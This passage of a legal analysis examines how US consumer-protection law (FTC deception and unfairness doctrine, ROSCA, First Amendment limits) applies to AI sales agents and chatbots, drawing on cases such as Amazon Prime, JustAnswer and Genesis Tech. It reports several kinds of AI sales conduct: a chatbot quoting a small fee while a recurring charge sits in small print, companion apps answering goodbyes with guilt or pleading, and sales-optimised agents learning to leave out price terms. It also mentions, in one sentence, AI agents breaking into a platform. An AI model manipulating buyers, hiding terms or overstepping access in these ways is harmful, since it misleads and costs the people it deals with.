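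A law might forbid sales agents to promote an annual plan to anyone who, according to the seller's own data, will probably quit within weeks. Because the plan is legal and the sales talk is true, the First Amendment protects the talk. Courts would probably accept that protecting people from predictable losses is a substantial interest. The third question is harder because the state would need evidence of the harm. In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), the Court rejected Florida's ban on in-person solicitation by accountants because the state had no real evidence of the harm it feared. Defenders of a law on annual plans would face a similar problem, since no published study has followed buyers from an AI-assisted purchase to their later satisfaction. On the fourth question, the seller could argue that refunds or disclosure would protect buyers without banning any speech.

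Opponents would rely mainly on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Vermont had restricted drug companies' use of doctors' prescribing records in marketing, partly because the records made sales pitches more effective. The Court struck the law down and held that a state may not burden truthful speech for fear that people will make bad decisions. Opponents could also cite *Chiles v. Salazar* (March 2026). According to Sayyed, the Court applied strict standards to viewpoint-based rules even when licensed professionals speak with people one on one. A law that let an agent talk a customer out of a plan but not into it might count as viewpoint-based.

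Supporters also have good precedents for narrower laws. In *Ohralik* (1978), the Court let Ohio discipline a lawyer who solicited young accident victims in person, one of them in her hospital bed, because this can pressure people into deciding without reflection. In *Florida Bar v. Went For It* (1995), it upheld a 30-day ban on lawyers' letters to accident victims and their families. A rule against companion chatbots making sales offers when users say goodbye would similarly restrict the timing of a pitch. Users can close an app more easily than they can leave a hospital bed, but in the goodbye experiment many kept replying out of politeness. And unlike most chatbot users, the doctors in *Sorrell* were professionals used to weighing sales pitches. A narrow rule about timing therefore has a reasonable chance of surviving, while a general ban on exploiting buyers' mistakes would probably fail.

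The government has more freedom to require disclosure. Under *Zauderer* (1985), it can generally make companies state "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think this rule might cover a chatbot's standing instructions, partly because the text already exists. The fitness company's forecast also already exists, but the company could object that a prediction about one person is neither factual nor uncontroversial. A notice giving the share of past customers who were still using the plan after three months would be easier to defend.

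### Verdicts on the three cases

The fitness plan is probably not deceptive. The agent says nothing false, and the FTC would have trouble proving that buyers take an offer to mean that the company expects them to keep training. Easy cancellation would not be a defense, since the FTC does not accept even a money-back guarantee as one, though it may be less inclined to prosecute a seller who honors the guarantee. Clear renewal terms, which a separate statute covers, would not be a defense either. The plan would probably be deceptive if the agent had promised the user that she would keep going, or had told her that the annual plan was the best value for her.

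The companion upgrade may or may not be deceptive. "We'll become so close" is vague and describes a feeling, which makes it harder to call false. But when a company targets a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would respond. A lonely user may take these words seriously from a chatbot she has confided in. If the company's surveys showed that people who upgrade feel no closer than before, the promise would be hard to defend. The way the chatbot introduces the offer also matters. In a case against Encyclopaedia Britannica, the FTC found deception because salespeople had misrepresented why they were contacting people, even though customers learned the truth before buying. A companion that says it has something important to tell the user, and then quotes a price, misrepresents its purpose in much the same way.

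The sponsored recommendation is the strongest case for deception. If the payment influenced the praise or the doubts, and shoppers took the comparison to be impartial, the recommendation is probably deceptive despite its label. The FTC would have to prove that the payment had this influence, perhaps from the assistant's instructions or by comparing what it writes about the same blender with and without a sponsor. A company that sold only the position and had its assistant judge every product by the same standard would probably be within the law.

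## Consent to recurring charges

If the fitness plan renews every January until the user cancels, the company also needs her valid consent to the later charges. Such a sale contains a negative option, a contract term that treats the customer's silence as consent to be charged. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining negative option billing* that the definition covers any failure to act, so it includes ordinary monthly subscriptions and free trials that turn into paid plans.

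The main federal statute is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, or ROSCA. It requires online sellers to clearly and conspicuously disclose all material terms before they obtain a customer's billing information, get her express informed consent before they charge her, and give her a simple way to stop the charges. If a company knew or should have known that it was breaking these rules, the FTC can seek civil penalties, which it generally can't do for a first violation of Section 5.

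None of ROSCA's three duties concerns how much the customer will use what she pays for. The law could help with mispredicted satisfaction only if "informed" consent requires her to understand more than the terms of the deal.

### Amazon Prime

The largest ROSCA case began in June 2023, when the FTC sued Amazon over its Prime membership. The agency said Amazon made it hard to complete a purchase without also joining. According to B99.9 FM's *Amazon to pay $2.5 Billion to settle FTC case*, the FTC alleged that many customers saw a button to finalize an order with no notice that it would also start a Prime subscription. Shoppers who wanted to decline had to click "No, I don't want Free Shipping." In its 2023 complaint, the FTC said the cancellation process, which Amazon had named "Iliad" after Homer's epic, had four pages, six clicks and fifteen options.

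The FTC also obtained internal Amazon documents, including one in which someone wrote that "subscription driving is a bit of a shady world" and another that called unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer" (Alston & Bird, 2025). Amazon argued that it told customers the terms before charging them, that cancelling was straightforward, and that some errors were unavoidable in such a large program.

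On September 17, 2025, Judge John Chun decided part of the case without a trial, finding that Amazon had broken the law by collecting billing information before fully disclosing Prime's terms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion Over Prime Subscriptions*. The law firm Goodwin (2025) adds that he rejected Amazon's argument that ROSCA was too vague. He also held that two of the three executives the FTC had sued would share liability for any violations the agency proved, because they had known about the problems or been recklessly indifferent to them.

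The judge left the rest of the case to a jury. The trial opened on September 22, and the parties settled on its fourth day, before the jury reached a verdict. The court's finding therefore covers only the timing of Amazon's disclosures. The claims that Amazon enrolled people without their consent and obstructed cancellation remain allegations, though unusually frank documents support them.

Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The refunds average about $43 for each of an estimated 35 million customers, though the FTC called them full relief. PBS reported that automatic refunds would go up to $51, which is less than four months of Prime at $14.99 a month. The settlement equals less than three weeks of Amazon's subscription revenue, which exceeded $12 billion in one quarter.

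Under the settlement, customers who had joined through one of the disputed sign-up pages got an automatic refund only if they had used no more than three Prime benefits in any twelve-month period. Low use was treated as a sign that someone had never meant to join. But it could also reflect a satisfaction gap, since a customer who joined deliberately, expecting to use Prime every week, and then lost interest would look the same in Amazon's records.

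The settlement also requires Amazon to show a clear button for declining Prime, disclose the price, the dates of charges and the renewal terms during enrollment, and let people cancel by the same method they used to join. Amazon said that these requirements mostly meant keeping changes it had already made, according to Inside Retail's *Amazon fined $2.5 billion for duping Prime members*. Amazon must also pay for an independent supervisor, who will monitor the refunds but not the sign-up pages.

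### The chatbot that quoted $5

JustAnswer connects people with vets, lawyers, mechanics and other experts online. The FTC sued it in January 2026. The case is the nearest precedent for an AI sales agent because a chatbot told customers the price. The details below are allegations from the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026).

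A pet owner searching online for a vet clicks an ad and reaches a page where she has to talk to Pearl, a chatbot introduced as the "Veterinarian's Assistant". Pearl asks what is wrong with the pet, then offers her a form to "join JustAnswer for $5 (fully-refundable)" and promises to brief the vet while she fills it in. On a computer, the payment form appears beside the chat, so the $5 message stays on the screen as she types her card number. Small print above a large "Confirm now" button says that she will also pay a monthly fee, $39 in the FTC's example, that day and every month until she cancels.

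The form did state the fee, but the FTC argues that customers were unlikely to notice it, and that those who did would struggle to reconcile it with what Pearl had just told them. Davis+Gilbert, a law firm writing about a later case, warns companies that clear terms at payment may not make up for earlier messages that suggest a one-time price. When a chatbot makes the sale, most of the selling happens in those earlier messages.

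In 2021, JustAnswer tested two versions of the last message from its chatbot, Pearl. One offered to let people join "for only $1", and the other added "plus a monthly plan". In interviews, most people who saw the longer version understood that they were signing up for a membership right away. The longer version also led to significantly fewer sign-ups, and the company went ahead with the shorter one. Between February 2020 and July 2024, its staff tagged 679,035 complaints as coming from customers unaware of the recurring membership. In 2022 alone, about 238,000 people, more than 8% of active users, disputed a charge with their card company.

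JustAnswer replied that it had "met or exceeded all legal disclosure requirements" (PPC Land, 2026) and has asked the court to dismiss the case.

According to the FTC, the vast majority of JustAnswer's customers ask only one question. A monthly plan suits few such customers, and the company could see this in its records. If Pearl had stated the monthly fee clearly, JustAnswer might still have profited from pet owners who wrongly expected to ask more questions. But the FTC did not object to selling monthly plans to people who would use them once. Christopher Mufarrige, who heads its consumer protection bureau, said in the FTC's announcement that hiding the price kept people from deciding whether the service was "worth it to them". On this view, the seller must disclose the price but can leave customers to judge the value of the service.

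### A fitness plan with hidden terms

In June 2026 the FTC sued a network of companies known as Genesis Tech, whose products include a fitness app called MadMuscles. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) describes a customer who takes a quiz about her age, weight and goals, after which the website announces that her "personalized" tai chi plan is ready. She pays $15.19 for four weeks. The company states in the smallest text on an earlier page that the plan will renew at $39.99 a month. The FTC alleges that the plans are generic, that the site adds extra subscriptions without customers' knowledge, and that the cancellation feature often doesn't work.

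Another product, Wisey, sells courses for people with attention problems. Its quiz reports at least some symptoms no matter how the user answers, then predicts that she will have the life she wanted after 30 days on the plan. That prediction is close to the personal predictions that can make a sales agent's pitch deceptive.

The FTC nevertheless based none of its five counts on the prediction. Two concern undisclosed terms, one unauthorized charges, and the other two missing consent and difficult cancellation. A court temporarily halted the business at the agency's request.

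### What the other cases were about

The table also includes five other cases. Cleo AI offers cash advances through a finance app, Vonage sells internet phone service, Chegg sells study help, Uber One is Uber's paid membership, and Doxo is a bill-payment service.

| Company | What the FTC alleged | Legal basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Enrolled people in Prime without consent and obstructed cancellation | ROSCA, Section 5 | Judge found that it took billing details too early; settled for $2.5 billion (2025) |
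| JustAnswer | Chatbot quoted a small fee while the monthly fee was in small print | ROSCA, Section 5 | Company has moved to dismiss |
| Genesis Tech | Hid renewals, made unauthorized charges and obstructed cancellation | ROSCA, Section 5 | Temporary court order (2026) |
| Cleo AI | Overstated its cash advances and blocked cancellation by users who owed money | ROSCA, Section 5 | Settled for $17 million (2025) |
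| Vonage | Obstructed cancellation and kept charging people who had cancelled | ROSCA, Section 5 | Settled for $100 million (2022) |
| Chegg | Obstructed cancellation | ROSCA | Settled for $7.5 million (2025) |
| Uber | Gave unclear terms and made cancellation burdensome | ROSCA, Section 5, state laws | Judge let most claims proceed (2026) |
| Doxo | Hid the subscription's price and limits | ROSCA, Section 5 | Judge found its disclosures inadequate; settled for $2.1 million (2026) |

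Judges found violations in only two of the eight cases, Amazon and Doxo. Doxo had told subscribers that they could pay all their bills without delivery fees. The court called this "unequivocal and false", according to Orrick (2026), because the company had placed the fee waiver's limit behind two hyperlinks. The court left for trial whether Doxo's advertising was deceptive, because the parties disagreed about the impression it left on reasonable consumers. The FTC can thus win a ROSCA claim before trial by showing what a page omits, even when a deception claim still needs evidence of what people believed.

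Hidden terms are central to the actions against Amazon, JustAnswer, Genesis Tech, Uber and Doxo. These cases also tend to involve missing consent, since a customer can't agree to a charge she doesn't know about. The Vonage and Chegg cases are mainly about obstacles to cancelling, which also appear in the cases against Amazon, Genesis Tech, Cleo AI and Uber. *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)* (2026) describes a more recent suit against the retailer Lens.com over misleading prices and poorly disclosed ways to cancel a refill subscription.

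None of the eight cases rests on a customer's mistaken forecast. Even the case against Cleo AI, an AI company, concerned the size of its advances and how customers could cancel their subscriptions, rather than an overly persuasive assistant. This doesn't prove that a court would reject a case based on forecasts, because regulators have had plenty of companies to pursue for hiding prices. But a company could correctly conclude from the record that no seller had been punished for knowing that its customers would lose interest.

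### Click to cancel, and the states

The FTC tried to go further in October 2024 with its "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have made cancelling as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, before its main requirements took effect, because the FTC had skipped a preliminary cost-benefit analysis that the law requires for expensive rules. As Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* explains, the decision revived a 1973 rule that covers only "prenotification" plans. In these plans, a club regularly ships a product and bills members who don't refuse it in time, so the rule has little to do with fitness apps or chatbots.

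Two parts of the lost rule would have mattered for sales agents. It would have extended civil penalties to misrepresentations unrelated to the subscription's terms, which the law firm Steptoe regards as a dramatic expansion of the FTC's power. A company could then have faced a penalty if its agent made an unfounded promise that a user "will still be training in June." The rule would also have stopped companies from making people talk to a chatbot to cancel, unless they had talked to one when they signed up. A companion app that sold its upgrade in a chat could still have made users cancel there.

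In March 2026, the FTC restarted its rulemaking on recurring charges. According to Regulatory Oversight (2026), the FTC included no draft text in its notice and asked whether a new rule is necessary. It does not appear to have proposed a rule by early December.

Some states and cities have rules that add to ROSCA's duties on disclosure and cancellation. California's Automatic Renewal Law, among the most detailed, requires a yearly reminder and a notice 15 to 45 days before a plan of a year or more renews. Since July 2025, it has also required companies that make a counteroffer to someone cancelling online to keep a button on the screen that completes the cancellation. Massachusetts introduced regulations on subscriptions in September 2025, and New York City adopted click-to-cancel rules in July 2026 (Bode, 2026, *click to cancel*). These measures mostly help people who no longer want what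 they are paying for.

### Saying yes in a conversation

In the Amazon settlement, the FTC's *Stipulated Final Order* (2025) defines a clear and conspicuous disclosure as one that reasonable consumers can easily notice and understand. Lawyers developed this standard on web pages and paper forms, where the text stays in one place. In a chat, an agent may mention the price in its fourth message and ask for payment in its fortieth, after the price has scrolled out of view. An agent that answers a question about renewal with a link to the terms of service has the same weakness as Doxo.

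ROSCA requires the seller to provide "text" that discloses the terms, according to Hinshaw's *Ask and You Shall Receive a Recurring Subscription*. Read literally, this requirement prevents a voice assistant from selling a subscription by speech alone, even if it reads out the price slowly and plainly. The assistant would have to send the terms to the customer's phone before asking for her card. California's law accepts an audible disclosure at a volume and pace that people can understand, close in time to the request for consent, but this does not remove the federal requirement.

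An assistant may also already have the customer's card or access to an account she has connected. It is then unclear what it means to disclose the terms "before obtaining" billing information. The safest reading is that the assistant must disclose them before it uses the card for the new subscription. The Uber case may clarify this, because the judge let a claim about when Uber collected billing information proceed, according to GALA, a network of advertising lawyers.

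Consent can be ambiguous in a conversation. If the fitness agent describes a workout, mentions the annual plan and asks, "Ready to get started?", a user who replies "yes!" may be agreeing only to the workout. The company would have much better evidence of consent if the agent asked a separate question about the recurring charge, in a message that gave the amount, the date of the next payment and the way to cancel. The company should write that message itself and keep the model from rewording it. JustAnswer's test showed that candor reduced sales, so an agent trained to maximize sales could learn to leave out "plus a monthly plan" even if no executive chose to omit it.

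Unlike a checkout page, a conversational agent can also find out whether the customer has understood. It could ask her what she expects to pay next month and correct her if she is wrong. She may also reveal a mistake without being asked. If she writes "great, five dollars and I'm done" and the agent sends the payment form anyway, the company will find it hard to argue later that her consent was informed.

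A court would probably need new legislation before it required sellers to share their forecasts of a customer's behavior, because a forecast isn't a term of the transaction. ROSCA puts the requirement of informed consent right after the duty to disclose "material terms of the transaction", and the Doxo court concluded that customers could not give informed consent because the company had not disclosed the terms properly. One could argue that informed consent should also cover forecasts, since doctors have to tell patients how a treatment is likely to turn out as well as what it involves, and a company that forecasts five weeks of use knows how the plan is likely to turn out.

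### ROSCA and the three sales

The fitness plan complies with ROSCA because the user agrees to clear terms and can cancel easily. If the plan ends after a year without renewing, the statute doesn't apply. If the plan does renew automatically, the simple way to cancel that ROSCA requires lets her avoid a second $240 charge. In California, the notice before renewal would remind her to cancel, about ten months after she stopped training. But the duty to let customers stop recurring charges doesn't require a company to refund the first charge, which is the one she regrets.

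The companion upgrade could violate ROSCA, depending on details the case leaves open. If the chatbot says "stay close to me for $20" and takes payment before making clear that the charge recurs every month, the FTC could bring much the same case it brought against JustAnswer. If the chatbot gives the full terms first, the user's loneliness does not invalidate her consent under the statute. JustAnswer's employees had warned that customers in an emergency might miss the fee, but the FTC used this to show that the disclosure was inadequate, not that people under stress can't consent.

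The company faces greater legal risk when the user wants to leave. Five of the six companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested sometimes responded to a goodbye with guilt, pleading or a hint of something the user would miss. If subscribers had to tell the companion they were cancelling, and it responded in the same way, the FTC would have a good argument that the cancellation mechanism was not simple. In the Genesis Tech case, the FTC objected to a much milder obstacle, which was making customers explain why they wanted to cancel. A cancel button outside the chat would remove most of the problem.

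ROSCA does not apply to the sponsored recommendation if the shopper makes a one-time purchase of a blender. It would apply if the assistant recommended a coffee machine that came with a monthly delivery of pods. The duties fall on whoever charges the customer, so ROSCA may cover an assistant that takes payment in the chat, but probably not one that only sends her to the manufacturer's website. Neither assistant would have to disclose under ROSCA that the manufacturer's payment had influenced its praise, because that payment is not a term of her purchase.

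## Unfair practices in US law

A deception case needs a misleading impression, and a ROSCA case needs a fault in the terms, the consent or the way to cancel. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which need involve neither. Since 1994, section 45(n) of title 15 of the US Code has allowed the agency to call a practice unfair only under three conditions:

1. The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
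2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

To find a practice unfair, the FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended harm. It may cite established public policy as evidence, but not as the main ground for its decision.

*International Harvester* (1984) shows why a seller's silence can count as unfair even when it isn't deceptive. Some of the company's gasoline tractors could spurt fuel when a farmer loosened the cap on a hot tank, and the resulting fires burned people, at least one fatally. The company knew about the danger for years before it adequately warned owners. The FTC did not call this deception, because buyers misunderstand countless features of a product and a seller can't correct every mistake. It found the silence unfair instead, because the injuries were serious and a warning would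 have cost relatively little. The fitness company's silence about its five-week forecast makes a weak deception case, but the FTC could still ask whether it is unfair.

### Disappointment, money and small losses

Congress took the three conditions from a policy statement that the FTC sent to two senators in December 1980. According to the statement, substantial injury usually means losing money, but unwarranted risks to health or safety can also count. Emotional harm ordinarily does not, although a footnote allows for extreme cases, which it compares to debt collectors' harassing late-night calls.

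The FTC came closer to relying on emotional harm in one of its two 2022 cases against Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite. It alleged that Epic had left voice and text chat on by default for children and teenagers, and that strangers had bullied and threatened some of them. Epic settled, so no court decided whether such harm was enough to make a practice unfair. A woman who feels let down by a fitness plan has not suffered comparable harm, so the FTC would have to base its case on what she paid.

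It is less obvious how much of the $240 to count. In its other case against Epic, the FTC alleged that confusing buttons led Fortnite players to buy things by accident, for example while trying to wake the game from sleep mode. Epic agreed to pay $245 million for refunds. The whole charge is a loss when someone never meant to buy, but the fitness customer meant to buy and got five weeks of training. If two payments on a $30 monthly plan would have covered those weeks, her loss is about $180.

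Even that figure assumes she would have cancelled the monthly plan on time. Many of the gym members DellaVigna and Malmendier studied kept paying after they stopped coming. If she had made eight monthly payments before remembering to cancel, she would also have paid $240, so the annual plan would have cost her nothing extra. The FTC would therefore need to know what similar customers do when they get a different offer.

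Small individual losses can add up to a substantial injury. The pest-control company Orkin had sold customers lifetime guarantees that they could keep for a fixed annual fee. In 1980 it raised the fee for about 200,000 of them, which brought in more than $7 million over the next few years. In *Orkin Exterminating Co. v. FTC* (1988), a federal appeals court agreed that the increase caused substantial injury, although each customer lost little. If 100,000 fitness customers each lost $180, the total would be $18 million. A $20 monthly charge for an AI companion could also add up to a large sum.

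The company would probably reply that these customers' own optimism caused the loss. Another appeals court rejected a similar defense in *FTC v. Neovi* (2010). Neovi ran a website where people could create checks, but it did not adequately verify that they controlled the bank accounts, and fraudsters used the site to draw on other people's money. The court held that Neovi had caused the injury even though others committed the fraud, because it had built and run the system they used and had reason to know what was happening. On that reasoning, a sales agent can cause a loss without being its only cause. But the FTC would still have to show that the agent's sales methods contributed to the loss, which would be hard if the user would have bought the same plan from a plain web page.

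### Avoiding a mistake one cannot see

Most arguments about misprediction will depend on whether the buyer could have avoided it. In its 1980 statement, the FTC said that it normally relies on people to compare what is available and choose well. It brings unfairness cases to stop sellers who unreasonably create or take advantage of an obstacle to free choice, "not to second-guess the wisdom of particular consumer decisions". The words "take advantage" help the fitness customer because they cover a seller who didn't create the obstacle. But the FTC's examples are all more drastic than a cheerful chat about exercise. One company took a furnace apart for "inspection" and refused to put it back together until the owner bought its services. Other sellers promoted fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients.

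The tractor case offers a better argument. Farmers knew how to keep the fuel cap closed, and many knew that opening it on a hot engine was bad practice. But the FTC found that they could not reasonably avoid the fires, because they didn't understand how serious the danger was. Knowing how to prevent an injury helps little if a person sees no need to do it. The fitness customer likewise knows how to buy a single month. She may even know that most people give up, but while she is excited, she doesn't believe that she will.

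The comparison has a weakness, because a farmer could not have learned about the fuel from his own habits, whereas the customer may remember two earlier memberships that she stopped using. A court could reasonably expect adults to know this much about themselves. Research on learning helps her somewhat, because people tend to misremember their predictions, but judges have not treated ordinary overconfidence as something people can't reasonably avoid. Her argument would be much stronger if the company had tested a notice that showed customers their own forecasts, found that many switched to the monthly plan, and then dropped the notice. That would show that customers could avoid the loss if they had the information and that the company had decided to withhold it.

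In *Orkin*, the court explained that people can avoid an injury in advance, if they have reason to expect it, or reduce the damage afterwards. A free trial is meant to help people avoid the injury in advance, but it works only if it outlasts their excitement. Someone who starts a seven-day trial on January 2 learns only how much she likes exercise just after making a New Year's resolution. In the car dealer model, the buyer predicts her excitement correctly only for the first month, so a month's trial would seem to confirm her expectations. The person exercising would learn far more from a trial that lasted until March.

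Cancelling limits the damage for the companion's user, who pays monthly, but not for the fitness customer, who has paid for a full year. A right to a refund would help her, but courts haven't accepted that a refund fully remedies the injury. The court in *Neovi* found that victims were injured even when their banks restored the money, because getting it back took time and trouble.

A federal judge, John Coughenour, reasoned similarly in April 2016 when he ruled against Amazon over in-app purchases. Children playing games Amazon had labeled free could run up charges without a parent's approval. Amazon pointed out that it had refunded many parents, but the judge counted the time they spent pursuing refunds as a further injury. He also found that people could not be expected to guard against charges in an app labeled free. Unlike the fitness customer, who knew she was making a purchase, the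 children's parents had no idea that one was possible. The ruling makes easy refunds a weaker defense for sellers, but it doesn't establish that people cannot avoid purchases they make deliberately.

### Experiments on resisting dark patterns

Judges usually rely on common sense to decide what people can reasonably avoid, but researchers can test this. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, asked American adults to complete a survey about privacy, then told them that they had been enrolled in an identity theft protection plan. The plan was free for six months, then cost either $2.99 or $8.99 a month unless they cancelled. The plan did not exist, but participants thought their money was at stake.

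The control group could accept or decline. In the mild version, the screen recommended accepting and offered "other options" instead of a plain refusal. People who chose those options had to confirm that they did not want to protect their data and give a reason. The aggressive version added several screens about identity theft, with a timer that delayed the button for moving on, and a confusingly worded final question. The table shows the results that Strahilevitz (2022) presented to California's privacy agency. The last column counts people who dropped out as having declined.

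| Version | Accepted the plan | Accepted, counting dropouts as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain choice | 11% | 11% |
| Mild dark pattern | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive dark pattern | 42% | 37% |

Among participants shown dark patterns, a higher price did not reduce acceptance. The aggressive version made people angry, while the mild one more than doubled acceptance without a comparable backlash. A company that cares about its reputation therefore has a reason to prefer mild tricks, and customer complaints won't reliably reveal them. Less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild version, so a trick that a judge would easily see through may still work on many other people.

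In a second experiment, the same researchers tested individual techniques. Hiding information, asking trick questions and making refusal laborious raised acceptance the most, and loaded language raised it moderately. Messages urging people to act immediately did not raise it. This is some reassurance about sales agents that only hurry a buyer, although on-screen text is easier to ignore than an agent that replies.

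In an experiment by Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues, obstacles in a sign-up process led people to give up more privacy even when they had been told to protect it. The experiment, reported in *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, tested the argument by some critics of regulation that people who care about the outcome can protect themselves. University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* describes how more than 1,700 people signed up for a fake video-streaming service and made six privacy choices. The researchers told half of them to choose the most private settings and the other half to choose as usual. Some participants faced obstacles such as repeated prompts to reconsider, less visible information, defaults that favored sharing data, or extra clicks to refuse.

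These experiments are good evidence that people often can't avoid the effects of a misleading or obstructive design, even when they have a clear goal. They are weaker evidence about the fitness plan, where the terms are clear and declining takes one word. Nobody in either study had to predict how much they would enjoy something months later. The first experiment also ended before anyone could cancel, so it doesn't show how many people would have avoided the monthly fee that began after six free months.

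### Weighing satisfied buyers against disappointed ones

If the FTC proves an unavoidable injury, it must still weigh that injury against the practice's benefits. Under the 1980 statement, it must also consider the burdens of any remedy, such as paperwork, restrictions on information and weaker incentives to innovate. The annual plan saves $120 for a customer who trains for the whole year, since she pays $240 instead of $360 in monthly payments, but a customer who quits after five weeks pays $180 more than she would have paid monthly.

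If every buyer either quits after five weeks or trains all year, the total savings outweigh the losses only when more than 60% train all year. If just 20 out of 100 do, they save $2,400 in total and the other 80 lose $14,400. This calculation leaves out people who quit in between (the two plans cost the same after eight months) and people who value the annual plan because it commits them to exercise. The company may be able to offer a low annual price only because so many customers stop coming, in which case some of what the quitters lose pays for the others' discount.

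The result depends even more on how the FTC defines the practice. If the practice is selling annual plans, every satisfied customer counts as a benefit. But most satisfied customers don't count if the practice is offering the plan mainly to people the company expects to quit, because they would have been offered it anyway. Suppose the company's forecast is right about 90 of every 100 people it targets. The ten who keep training save a total of $1,200, and the 90 who quit lose a total of $16,200. People could still buy the plan if the targeting stopped, so most of the plan's benefits would remain, and the FTC would have a much better case against the targeting than against the plan itself.

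Disclosure could also preserve the benefits, because a company that shows customers their forecasts, or first recommends a single month, can still sell annual plans to those who want them. The FTC compared costs in roughly this way in the tractor case, where the company could have warned farmers without taking tractors off the market. Once a company has made a forecast, displaying it costs almost nothing. But disclosure will wrongly discourage some customers, including people who would have trained all year, and the FTC would have to include that harm in its comparison.

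### Why the FTC is cautious

Congress has punished the FTC for using this power ambitiously. In 1978 the agency's staff proposed restricting television advertising to children, including a ban on all advertising to those too young to understand that an ad is trying to sell them something. The staff's reasoning resembles the argument about misprediction because it concerned people who could not correct for a seller's influence. The Washington Post wrote in an editorial that the plan would turn the agency into "a great national nanny", according to Techdirt. In 1980 Congress briefly let the FTC's funding lapse and barred it from using unfairness as the basis for rules on children's advertising.

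The FTC issued the 1980 statement partly to reassure Congress. The agency had previously also considered whether a practice offended public policy or was unethical, but the statement made injury the main ground for finding a practice unfair and dropped ethics as an independent ground. In a 2003 speech, an FTC official said that the agency had misused its unfairness authority in the 1970s and then almost entirely avoided using it in the 1990s. Some state courts still apply the older criteria under their own consumer statutes, so a state attorney general might win a case about misprediction that the FTC would lose.

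More recently, the FTC retreated in its case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate detailed customer reviews from very little input. In 2024, the agency alleged that this feature could fill the internet with fake reviews, and it obtained an order barring the company from offering it. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, argued in dissent that unfairness requires proof of substantial and unavoidable injury, and that the possibility of others misusing a general tool was not enough. After Ferguson became chair, the FTC vacated the order in December 2025, saying that the original case had not met the law's requirements and had burdened AI innovation.

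Rytr differed from a fitness company that uses an AI agent to sell its own plans. The harm in Rytr's case would have come from customers who published fake reviews, while the fitness company is responsible for its own sales. The reversal matters more to businesses that supply such agents to others. It also suggests that Ferguson's FTC would want evidence of actual losses before acting against a new sales technique, and might not accept a laboratory experiment as proof.

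Ferguson has been much firmer about companies' responsibility for what their agents do. At a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, he called for enforcing existing law before considering new powers. He criticized people for describing AI agents as if they were human to protect the companies behind them. He argued that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He also said that "audit trails tell the real story", which Zweifel-Keegan takes to mean that companies will need detailed records of who authorized an agent's task and what limits applied.

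On this view, a fitness company could not escape liability by saying that its agent had learned by itself that excited people buy annual plans. Ferguson was talking mainly about security, though. Even if the company were responsible for a sale, the FTC would still have to prove all three conditions to show that the sale was unfair.

The FTC would also have trouble getting refunds for customers. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the provision the agency had long used to seek refunds directly in federal court doesn't authorize them. The FTC can still sue for refunds after completing its own administrative process, but it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. That would be difficult under a theory no court had accepted. Unless the company agreed to a settlement, a first case about misprediction would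 probably lead to an order to change the sales agent rather than refunds for its customers.

### How far the law should stretch

The main reason for caution is that a broad theory of unfairness would have no obvious limit. People overestimate how often they will use bread makers, language courses and holiday homes, and sellers usually know it. If every predictable disappointment were an unfair practice, the FTC could rewrite the rules for much of retail without a vote in Congress. TechFreedom's *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022) argues that restraint is the agency's best defense against claims that Congress has given it too much lawmaking power. Since 2024, courts have been less willing to defer to agencies' readings of the statutes they enforce, so they could easily reject an expansive interpretation of "reasonably avoidable".

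The D.C. Circuit (1985) upheld an FTC ban on some harsh terms in consumer loans, including ones that let a lender take part of a borrower's wages without a court judgment. Lenders had argued that the agency could act only against deceit, coercion or hidden information. The FTC had found that borrowers reasonably paid little attention to what would happen if they defaulted, since few expected to. This is the most useful precedent for the fitness customer, because the borrowers also failed to protect themselves against a future they thought unlikely. However, many of them defaulted because they lost a job or fell ill, and a court may have less sympathy for someone who lost interest in exercise.

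Supporters of a broader approach argue that online markets discipline sellers poorly. Crawford, Crémer and colleagues (2023), in *Consumer Protection for Online Markets and Large Digital Platforms*, note that Amazon sold more than 300 million items during one Prime Day sale, so it has little to fear from any small group of unhappy customers. They treat exploiting behavioral biases as a matter for consumer law and think many improvements would need only small legal changes. They also want regulators to employ people who understand companies' experiments on customers. The law professor Luke Herrine proposes a more fundamental change. He would reinterpret injury, avoidability and the weighing of benefits in terms of whether sellers dominate consumers.

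Herrine's approach would better describe a relationship in which one side holds years of data about the other, but it would move the FTC away from the test that Congress wrote after the fight over children's advertising. The FTC could make a narrower argument without a new theory: a seller unreasonably takes advantage of an obstacle to free choice when it uses its data to find people who are likely to overestimate their own use, and then offers them the product they are least likely to use. But companies may adapt to such a rule. According to the University of Chicago Law School, Strahilevitz and other researchers studying California's rules on dark patterns have found that the rules work, but that companies exploit gaps in them and invent new designs.

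### Verdicts on the three cases

The fitness plan is probably not unfair. Customers' combined losses could be substantial and could outweigh the savings of those who keep training, but a court would probably find that an adult who reads clear terms can avoid buying the annual plan. The case for unfairness would be even weaker if customers could get refunds for unused months. It could be stronger if records showed that the agent offered the annual plan mainly to likely quitters, avoided mentioning the monthly plan to them, or waited for signs of excitement before making its offer.

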